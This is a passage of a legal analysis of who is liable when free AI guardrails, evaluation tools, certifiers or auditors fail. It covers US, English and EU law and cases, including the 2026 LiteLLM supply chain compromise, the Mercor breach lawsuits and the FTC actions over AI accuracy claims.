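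The rule partly serves to hold disappointed buyers to their contracts, where they could have bargained for protection. It also prevents one mistake from creating liability to everyone whose business it disrupts. Popular free software is an obvious candidate for the rule, because one faulty release can inconvenience thousands of companies in a day.

A retailer that loses sales because its guardrail blocks customers therefore has almost no negligence claim against the maintainer. A company that pays its staff to replace stolen passwords probably has none either. Wiped files are harder to classify, because courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. The customer who inhaled chlorine does not have this problem, because his medical bills and lost wages, though financial losses, result from a bodily injury.

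One exception to the economic loss rule matters for stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health care company and used some of the details to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data it had collected, and that the rule didn't bar the claim because this duty existed independently of any contract. Other states apply the rule differently. The employer had also required employees to provide their details, something the author of a free tool rarely requires of users.

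### Harm by a criminal

An attacker who slips malicious code into a free tool is liable for the damage, but victims can seldom find the attacker or collect from them. Victims may therefore sue whoever made the attack easier. That party generally isn't liable, because people don't usually have a duty to stop strangers from committing crimes.

Section 449 of the Restatement states an exception where the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent. In that case, the act doesn't relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. The court in *Dittman* likewise refused to excuse the employer on the ground that thieves had taken the data. A maintainer who holds a key that can publish code to thousands of machines has to expect that criminals want it, so leaving the key exposed could be negligent.

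Whether a maintainer owes a duty of care depends heavily on what they know about the danger. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the owner wasn't liable, partly because nobody had told it about earlier fires there. A maintainer who learns that someone may have stolen their publishing key, but leaves it active, would find it much harder to rely on that case.

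### *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan*

The best-known attempt to make open-source developers answerable to strangers was a London lawsuit by Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright. Tulip claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion and alleged that hackers had taken the private keys, the secret codes needed to move the coins. It sued 16 defendants, most of them individual developers, and demanded that they change the software so that it could get its coins back.

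Tulip relied less on negligence than on the argument that the developers were fiduciaries, people who must act loyally in someone else's interests, as a trustee does. It also pleaded duties in tort, but as Tulip argued the case, those could arise only if the developers were fiduciaries. All the defendants lived abroad, so Tulip first had to show that its claim had a realistic prospect of success. The High Court held in March 2022 that it had none.

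The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023. In *Tulip v Van der Laan*, Lord Justice Birss (2023) reasoned that anyone can propose a change to bitcoin's software, but only the developers with the passwords to the official code can put it into effect. These developers therefore make decisions on behalf of bitcoin owners, who have no choice but to leave their property in the developers' care. He concluded that the developers arguably had a duty not to add features that served themselves at the expense of the owners' security, and arguably also a duty to fix bugs that people reported to them. A duty to move stolen coins to safety would go further, but he thought a court might "realistically" include it.

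The developers replied that they were a large, shifting group with no organisation, and that the people who run the network would refuse such a change. Birss held that only a trial could settle those facts. The court decided only that the case raised "a serious issue to be tried", not that a duty existed.

Birss relied on the developers' exclusive control of the software and on the bitcoin owners' property existing only within it. An outsider who submits a validator to a guardrail project has no such control over the software or its users' property. A company that dislikes how a maintainer handles bugs can also change its own copy or use another guardrail, whereas a bitcoin owner who writes a fix can't put it into effect alone. Some lawyers overstated Birss's reasoning. According to New Law Journal (2023), they said that a win for Tulip would mean that anyone who had ever contributed open-source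 code owed duties to all its users, and that developers could face billion-dollar claims from people they had never dealt with.

The reasoning applies better to the release of new versions. Only the maintainer and those it authorises can publish under the project's name on PyPI, and every user who installs updates from there depends on the maintainer to keep that access secure.

The trial never took place. In a separate case, the High Court found that Wright had not invented bitcoin and had lied extensively. The law firm Freshfields reports that Tulip voluntarily dropped its claim in April 2024, and Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024) dates the formal notice to 16 April. The Court of Appeal's judgment still supports the view that such a duty is arguable, but no English court has decided that a developer owes one.

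### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026, an attack that began with a free security tool reached a company holding personal data on tens of thousands of people. The tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws and exposed secrets. LiteLLM's developers ran it as a routine check in the automated system that builds and publishes their software.

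LiteLLM is a gateway rather than a guardrail, and its basic job is to route an application's requests to models from many providers. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, an analysis by the security company NetSPI, put the tool's downloads at 95 million in the preceding month. Because LiteLLM connects to so many providers, it often runs on machines that hold valuable access keys.

The attack on Trivy was public knowledge before LiteLLM's users were attacked. On 23 March, a member of a security mailing list warned that the Trivy attack was continuing and seemed to be growing. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) told the same list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the attackers had apparently used Trivy to compromise other packages.

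In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers report that an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the project's normal release process. A second version, 1.82.8, followed soon after. The maintainers believe the attacker got in with credentials stolen through Trivy. The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that imitated one of LiteLLM's own.

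The second version was more dangerous because it added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run even if no application used LiteLLM. According to the security company Integrity360, the file accidentally kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company, whose staff then found the malware. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI. It also says that somebody using the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

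The length of the exposure is uncertain. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the package after about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. These times are hard to reconcile if FutureSearch was the first to tell PyPI. A careful user should go by the longer period, since LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their machines, and says in a follow-up post that PyPI had deleted both versions by then.

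Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe, as were those who used its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-made package that included only specified versions of other software. Users who let their systems fetch the latest version automatically were at risk, including some who had LiteLLM only because another program they used had installed it.

The maintainers replaced their credentials, brought in Google's security firm Mandiant and stopped releasing new versions. They resumed on 30 March with a publishing system that kept its stages more separate. They also compared earlier releases with the public source code and found no sign of tampering.

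Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a major breach through the attack on LiteLLM, as Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. According to ComplianceHub, a website on regulatory compliance, Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, recorded interviews and passports. ComplianceHub's date of 27 March for the LiteLLM attack must be wrong, because Coopersmith had already reported the attack on the 24th.

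Meta stopped working with Mercor, but the loss doesn't seem to have ruined the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation.

### *White and Beltran v. Mercor*

Mercor's contractors began suing the company on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in one federal court in California that month, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported at least seven lawsuits in total by 23 April. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence and breach of an implied contract among the claims. Lisa Gill, who wants to represent more than 40,000 people, alleges that Mercor didn't encrypt its data, require a second form of identification at login or watch for suspicious activity.

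As in *Dittman*, the plaintiffs in these suits gave their details to the company that lost them. The three California complaints that ComplianceHub describes name only Mercor as a defendant.

*White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corporation* (N.D. Tex., No. 6:26-cv-00143, amended complaint dated 5 April 2026) goes further. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran are suing Mercor, Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve, which had certified LiteLLM's security practices. They also accuse Mercor of recording contractors' screens and passing the material to ten unnamed AI companies. According to Law360's list of one lawyer's cases, *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, the court files the suit under personal injury, although the reported harm is mainly the loss of private information. Aqua Security, whose scanner was apparently the way in, is not a named defendant.

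These claims are all allegations. ComplianceHub's account, which covers the first days of the litigation, records no finding of liability against any defendant and no ruling on whether Berrie AI owed the contractors a duty of care. The case is separate from another *White v. Mercor* in the same court (No. 6:26-cv-00201), over whether Mercor misclassified its workers as independent contractors. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in June to send that dispute to private arbitration.

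A negligence claim against Berrie AI would face most of the difficulties already described. The contractors gave their data to Mercor and may never have heard of LiteLLM. It is also hard to argue that Berrie AI undertook to protect them, because a gateway's basic job is to route requests, not to protect people. If Texas law applies, *Torrington v. Stutzman* (2000) requires that the defendant took on a service it knew or should have known the plaintiff needed for protection, and that either the plaintiff relied on the defendant or the defendant increased the risk. Stolen data also isn't physical harm in the Restatement's sense.

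The plaintiffs have a better argument that doesn't rely on an undertaking. Berrie AI could publish code that ran on a huge number of machines, and it was foreseeable that a thief would use that power to steal secrets. On this theory, Berrie AI had a duty to run its publishing system carefully. The warning of 23 March would then matter a great deal, because a careful maintainer that used Trivy might have replaced its credentials that day. But a day was little time to act, and the thief may already have had the credentials. Berrie AI could also argue that a stolen key alone shouldn't have given anyone four terabytes of Mercor's data, which would shift the dispute to Mercor's own security and proof of causation.

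According to ComplianceHub, the complaint treats LiteLLM's later break with Delve as a tacit admission. A federal jury might never hear that argument, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. Without the rule, companies would be afraid to make such improvements. The rule would probably also stop plaintiffs from using LiteLLM's new publishing system in the same way.

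Even a successful claim might pay each person little. ComplianceHub cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payments were $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, 40,000 people would share at most $200,000, although passports and recorded interviews are more sensitive than the data many breaches expose. In litigation over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, a California judge has limited the class to nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without measuring the loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the judge refused to widen that order.

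### An unpaid individual, a foundation and a funded company

Courts apply the same standard of care to free and paid software. They ask what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, which include who the author is and what the author told users.

An unpaid individual who publishes a guardrail is the least likely to owe a duty. They usually promise little, have no dealings with the businesses that use the code and can stop work at any time. Even in *Tulip*, the High Court thought it unrealistic to require developers to stay on and keep making updates. The individual still shouldn't knowingly leave a stolen publishing key active, since replacing it may take only a few minutes. In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers for non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but it doesn't protect someone who works for no organisation.

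A foundation that looks after a project may take on a greater duty of care. If it announces that it reviews every release, or runs a team that answers security reports, it has undertaken a specific task that users can rely on. The Volunteer Protection Act protects the foundation's volunteers but not the foundation itself, although some states limit what a charity has to pay. Owning a project's name or holding its donations is a much weaker basis for a duty.

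Of the three, a venture-funded company is the most likely to owe a duty and to be able to pay damages for breaching it. It often gives the tool away to attract customers for a paid version, advertises its security, and employs people who could look after the publishing keys. It also knows who its paying customers are. But a duty to those customers doesn't automatically extend to people who download the free version, let alone to the people whose data those users hold. The attack on LiteLLM didn't affect customers of the hosted service, who had the closest relationship with the company. It exposed people who had installed the free package themselves, and their claim to a duty is weaker.

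## Who answers for a wrong test result or accuracy claim

A wrong test result does harm only when someone relies on it. Suppose the integrator ran a free evaluation tool on the retailer's chatbot before launch, and the tool reported safe answers to 99 of 100 dangerous questions. The integrator gave the retailer this score, so the retailer dropped its plan to have staff review answers about chemicals, which would have caught the advice about bleach and acid.

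Lawyers call the retailer's step reliance. A person relies on a statement when they act, or skip a precaution, because of it. Reliance is central to a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information.

### Careless statements and who may rely on them

The Restatement describes two versions of this claim in US law. Section 311, which the California Court of Appeal quoted in full in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), covers physical harm. Someone who negligently gives false information is liable if another person reasonably acts on it and the action hurts that person or a third person whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. The speaker can be negligent in checking the information or in communicating it. Under section 311, the retailer's reliance on the test could be enough for the customer's claim, even though the customer never heard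 of the test.

Section 552 covers financial loss and is much narrower. The speaker must have given the information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which they had a financial interest. The only people who can sue are those the speaker meant to guide or knew the recipient would pass the information to. They must also have relied on it in roughly the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind. According to the official comments, someone who gives information purely as a favour, with no financial interest in it, has no duty of care under this section. That protects most hobbyists who publish a testing tool, but probably not a company that gives one away to attract customers.

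The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied, free of charge, that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone with special skill who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". A tester who writes the same words on a report may get the same protection against claims for financial loss, although UK law now requires a business's disclaimer of this kind to be reasonable.

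Courts limit who can sue over an inaccurate statement because a statement can reach many more people than a product. A defective ladder injures the few people who climb it, but any number of companies can read a test report and risk any amount of money on it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had approved a borrower's misleading accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because doing so could expose accountants to liability in "an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This concern applies strongly to free evaluation tools, because people post the results on public leaderboards for anyone to use.

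### The tool's author, the tester and the publisher

One person may write the test software, another may run it and interpret the result, and a third may publish or certify that result. Sometimes a single company does all of this. When the work is split, who answers for a wrong result depends on where the mistake arose.

Suppose a scoring bug makes the tool pass the chatbot because the chatbot apologises for a blocked drain before recommending the acid. The tool's author made this mistake but never made a statement about this chatbot. If the author is an unpaid hobbyist, section 552 gives the retailer no claim for its financial losses. The injured customer could try section 311, which doesn't require a business interest, but he would have to persuade a court that a program's output is information its author gave to the integrator. He would also have to show that the integrator acted reasonably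 in trusting a free tool without reading the answers behind the score, when reading even a few dozen would probably have exposed the bug.

The integrator is therefore easier to hold liable than the author. It gave the retailer the score as part of its business and knew what the retailer would use it for. The author is more likely to be liable if users had reported the bug months earlier and the project kept recommending the tool without a warning. An integrator's risk also rises if it learns of the bug after launch and keeps quoting the old score.

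Suppose the software works perfectly, but the 100 questions are about weapons and hacking, with none about cleaning products. The score is accurate for those questions, but the integrator wrongly infers from it that the chatbot is safe for a shop selling bleach. The integrator is responsible for that inference. The test set's author would share responsibility only by describing the set as suitable for that use, for example by calling it a test of household safety.

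A correct score can also mislead when somebody overstates it. A seller might turn "It answered 99 of our 100 questions safely" into "99% safe" in a sales proposal, where the claim could also be an express warranty. One hundred questions is too small a sample to rule out a much worse product, because a chatbot that fails 5% of the time would fail no more than one question in about 4% of such tests. The seller has made a false statement, and so has a certifier that repeats it without checking, but the tool's author and a tester who reported the sample size properly have not.

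### Accuracy claims by Workado and Evolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act on a false accuracy claim without showing that anyone relied on it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and a claim counts as deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them.

The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* that Workado had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado hadn't built or trained the model behind the detector, or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, and published it as open source. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing, and for a time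 charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

The students had also published their results on non-academic text. The model's best accuracy, the share of all texts it judged correctly, was 74.5%, but it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts and missed the other 46.8%. If both results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have judged about 96% of the human texts correctly. Accuracy and the share of AI texts caught are easy to confuse, and the FTC did so when it announced the settlement, giving 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate".

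The complaint names only Workado. The students had stated their model's purpose and published its unfavorable results, which is about the best protection a free tool's author can have against a claim of misrepresentation. According to the FTC, the final order of August 2025 requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well its AI detectors work. The company must also email eligible customers about the settlement, but the announced terms include no refunds.

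Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Guardrails have the same trade-off, so a claimed miss rate means little unless the seller gives the false alarm rate at the same setting.

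The FTC also objected to how Evolv had used a test report. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv had promoted a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". Evolv had allegedly helped design the test, sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings. NBC Chicago compared the 25-page report that Evolv released with a 52-page version that became public by mistake. According to the longer version, the scanner detected only 58% of knives and missed two very small handguns. Evolv said the FTC had been more concerned with its marketing, PYMNTS reported.

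Evolv settled, and a *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) from a federal court in Massachusetts ended the case. The order let some schools cancel their contracts, but they got no money back. As Ferguson noted, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC can't obtain money through the procedure it used here. The stabbed student would have to sue separately, and would again have to prove that someone's reliance on the claim led to the injury.

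State governments have begun to challenge what AI companies claim about their guardrails. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes two lawsuits announced on 23 November. The states allege, but have not yet proved, that the companies behind the chatbot Grok told users its safeguards were effective while it was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Virginia relies entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design.

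### What courts have required of certifiers

A certifier invites people to rely on its judgment, and that reliance is usually what its client pays for. In *Hanberry*, a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, and the same day she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had taken money for the use of the seal and had either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

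The California Court of Appeal allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that the seal implied an independent examination by someone with expertise, and that Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to the sale. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court answered that a supposedly neutral expert can be liable for careless opinions too. The court also held that the seal's promise of a replacement or refund didn't limit Hearst's liability for an injury.

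The court rejected the warranty and strict liability claims because Hearst had at most implied that it had tested samples, not every pair. The same reasoning would help a body that certifies one version of a model if the developer later changes the model without telling it. The court decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether Hearst had been careless.

A publisher that carries someone else's claim without endorsing it is in a safer position. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court refused to hold a magazine liable for a product it had advertised but not endorsed. A website that lists scores sent in by developers is in a similar position to that magazine, but it becomes more like Hearst if it awards a "verified safe" badge for a fee.

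Physical injury was essential to *Hanberry*. The law firm Severson summarises a later California case in which a shopper complained about a certificate that chickens had been humanely raised. Section 311 didn't help her because she had suffered no physical injury, and the other route was open only to a limited class of people. The legal research service Alexi reproduces a passage in which the trial court remarked that the shopper had found no case holding a producer liable merely because someone thought the certifier's standards were lax. An AI company whose model honestly passes a weak test could make the same argument.

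Testing laboratories can also be liable under section 324A, the rule on voluntary undertakings. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a worker in Virginia. Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing body, had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards, and the local fire code allowed officials to rely on such listings. A federal court in Delaware, applying Virginia law, refused to dismiss the claim before trial. It found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability.

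The judge compared the risk to the worker with what it would have been if the laboratory had tested carefully. Many other courts prefer to compare it with the risk if the laboratory had done nothing. The difference may not have mattered in this case, because the listing had helped the manufacturer sell that extinguisher to that building.

English courts have reached different conclusions about whether inspectors owe a duty of care to third parties. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. His organisation, an association of amateur flyers, owed one too. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a ship inspection society owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor let a damaged ship sail. A duty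 would not be fair, just and reasonable, the court held, chiefly because it would upset how international shipping rules, and the insurance based on them, divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners. The society's work for safety at sea also counted against a duty.

### *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* and what followed

EU law requires some products to pass a check by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes a claim against one such body. Schmitt received breast implants made by the French company PIP in 2008. French authorities found in 2010 that PIP had been using industrial silicone, and she had the implants removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had audited PIP's quality system,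 for €40,000.

The court held that a notified body's work on medical devices is meant to protect patients, even though the manufacturer pays for it, but that the body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. If evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, the body must do whatever is needed to meet its obligations. The court left it to national law to determine whether a patient can claim damages from the body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*).

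Those courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had ignored a warning sign. In another PIP case in February 2020, the same court held that a careless notified body can be liable to patients, and sent the case back to the lower court to examine the facts. The Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

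Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, consider how the judgment affects private certification more widely. The judgment's reasoning could matter for AI because the EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems. But an organisation that runs a free scanner for a client isn't a notified body, and can't be assumed to have the same duty to the public.

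### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused it in *Delve* of faking compliance for hundreds of customers and then lying about it. LiteLLM had obtained a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses how a company protects its customers' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

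The Texas lawsuit over the Mercor breach repeats these accusations and adds to them. According to ComplianceHub, the complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, built from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before customers supplied any evidence. It also alleges invented records of board meetings and security tests. Delve hasn't been found liable for any of this, and Mercor was not a Delve customer.

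Even if every allegation is true, the contractors who sued would have trouble proving reliance, because they had little reason to look at LiteLLM's certificates. Section 311 would let them use Mercor's reliance instead of their own, but it requires physical harm. Section 552 covers financial loss, but they would have to show that they themselves relied on the certificates and belonged to the limited group for whom Delve supplied the certificates. They may do better with a fraud claim, since courts let more people sue over a deliberate lie, but fraud also normally requires reliance.

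Mercor would have a stronger claim than its contractors if it chose LiteLLM because of the certificates, as ComplianceHub says it did. Delve must have expected its customers to show the certificates to other businesses. But a SOC 2 report covers a defined system, and a report on LiteLLM's paid service might not have covered the free package that the attacker poisoned. Mercor would also have to show that a genuine audit would have led LiteLLM to protect its publishing credentials better.

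Mercor's reliance would also need to have been reasonable. ComplianceHub advises companies to request the full audit report instead of trusting a badge on a website, verify the auditor's accreditation, and find out which controls the auditor tested and over what period. It is suspicious of several certificates sold together for under $15,000 and delivered in under 60 days. As ComplianceHub describes it, the complaint names no audit firm as a defendant, although a firm that signed a report without doing the work would be the closest equivalent to Hearst.

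### Outside auditors for AI companies

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that misses the date doesn't automatically break the law. But if it falsely claims in public to have an independent auditor, the FTC could treat that as deception.

A company that hires an auditor can sue it for careless work, whereas before it may have had only a free tool and its own staff. The auditor has a contract with the company and gives its opinion in the course of business, which meets the first requirement of section 552. Other people's rights depend heavily on whom the report is for. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors in a failed computer maker sued its auditor. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its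 client, and that outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor meant the report to influence them. A business customer would therefore have very little basis to sue over a confidential report to an AI company's board, but a much stronger one if the report named business customers among its intended readers.

People who suffer physical injury don't face the same limit, as *Hanberry* and *Hempstead* show, but they would still have to link the injury to the audit. An auditor hired to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures hasn't promised that the company's models are safe. Written standards would make carelessness easier to prove, because a court could compare the auditor's work with them. The minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

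If an auditor uses free software such as Inspect or garak and a scoring bug hides a dangerous ability, the auditor can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the tool, because the client is paying it partly to choose suitable methods and check their results. The auditor probably couldn't recover its losses from the tool's maintainer either, because the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences exclude that liability towards users. Auditors who depend on a free tool therefore have good reason to test it themselves and report the bugs they find.

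## When a free tool counts as a product in EU liability law

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software. Claimants will not need to prove a broken promise, carelessness or reliance. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Whether the new directive covers the developer of a free guardrail depends mainly on whether they supplied it in the course of business.

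The directive covers products first supplied or first used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The EU corrected this in May 2026, but some summaries, such as an August overview by Product Law Perspective, still give the original date.

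A guardrail that a company first supplied in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules. A later release can bring the guardrail under the new rules if it changes the product substantially, for example by giving it a new purpose that also increases the risk. An ordinary bug fix probably isn't a substantial change.

### National laws in Germany and Austria

An injured person generally can't sue a company under an EU directive itself. Each member state must first write the directive into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide by an Austrian communications professional who also builds software, reports that Germany has done so with a new Product Liability Act, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October.

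Austria is likely to be late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky found that public consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. Until Austria passes a law, its courts will have to interpret the existing 1988 act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. People who lose out because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state.

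Once the national laws exist, they should differ little, because Article 3 forbids rules stricter or milder than the directive's. The German government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is therefore a useful guide to the directive, especially as it comes with a long official explanation. The Vienna law professor Christiane Wendehorst (2026) observed in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the bill aims to copy the directive's substance exactly but changes its wording and structure considerably. For example, section 2 of the bill excludes non-commercial open-source software from the definition of a product, whereas the directive excludes it from its scope. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill before the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung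 des Produkthaftungsrechts*), so anyone relying on a particular section should check it against the published act.

### Software, source code and model weights

Under Article 4, a product is any movable thing, including software. In recital 13, the European Union counts AI systems as software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Software can be a product whether it runs on the user's machine or the user reaches it over the internet, so a guardrail that a retailer installs and one that a vendor runs as an online service can both be products.

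Information is not a product. Recital 13 gives as examples the contents of media files and e-books, and "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about print in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

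A manufacturer might argue that its chatbot's advice about drain cleaner is also only information. That argument seems weak, because the chatbot's function is to produce answers and the directive treats AI systems as products. It is even weaker for a guardrail, whose fault is failing to block something. But no court has applied the directive yet, and Nicolas (2026) expects in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that judges will have to work out when a software fault leads to compensation.

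The exclusion of "mere source code" is awkward for AI safety tools because many are written in Python, and Python users run the source files directly, without compiling them first. If an installable Python package were mere source code, a company could sell a defective guardrail and escape the directive because it wrote the tool in Python. A more sensible reading would treat code that people read, such as a listing in a textbook, as information and code that they run, such as a package on PyPI, as software.

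The directive does not mention model weights. A weights file resembles the content of a data file because it is a long list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. But those numbers largely determine which messages a guardrail model will flag, and the harm comes from running them. If a developer supplies weights with the code that runs them, the whole package is fairly clearly software.

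Weights on their own may also lead to liability. Article 4 defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is built into a product or connected to it. A company that builds downloaded weights into a chatbot is therefore liable for them as part of its own product. The company that supplied the weights commercially may also be liable, because in the Bundesregierung's view the maker of a component can be liable even if the component isn't itself a product. Its example is an online service that supplies traffic data to a car, but the same reasoning could apply to weights.

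To be exempt, a model must also qualify as open-source software, which Recital 14 describes as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives users these freedoms under Apache 2.0, although people disagree about whether weights without the training data count as open "source". Llama Guard 4 fits the description less well, because Meta's licence restricts how people may use it. Both models come from large companies, however, so their supply could count as commercial, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

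### The commercial-activity test

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes open-source software that is "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, the word "or" would exempt a guardrail that volunteers wrote and a company then sold. That reading conflicts with Recital 14, under which the directive should apply when someone supplies the software for a price. It is safer to assess each supplier separately, so the volunteers can be exempt even if the company that sells their work is not.

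Writing code for a project or contributing to one doesn't count as supplying it on the market. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't count either, unless the person does so as part of a business. Non-profit organisations are in principle outside the directive, but a foundation that sold certified copies of a free scanner would lose the exemption for those copies.

Recital 14 gives two clear signs of commercial supply. The first is a price, and the second, as in the Digital Content Directive, is personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free scanner shows the second sign if users must enter a work email address and the company passes it to its sales team. Collecting a crash report with a user's name in it does not count if the project uses it only to close a security hole. The statistics that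 NeMo Guardrails sends to NVIDIA are not personal data if they are truly anonymous, but NVIDIA also supplies a packaged version for live products, which is a separate reason to consider its activity commercial.

The hardest common case is a company that gives away a basic edition to attract customers for a paid one. The better view seems to be that the free edition counts as a product. Article 4 includes products that a business supplies "free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Januschewsky also thinks the business context matters more than the zero price, though with some doubt. A vendor could argue that recital 14 mentions a price and personal data but not marketing benefits, and that its purpose is to avoid hampering innovation. But if only payment in money or data counted, the rule on products supplied free of charge would have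 very little effect on software. A vendor that uses a free edition as advertising should therefore plan on being liable.

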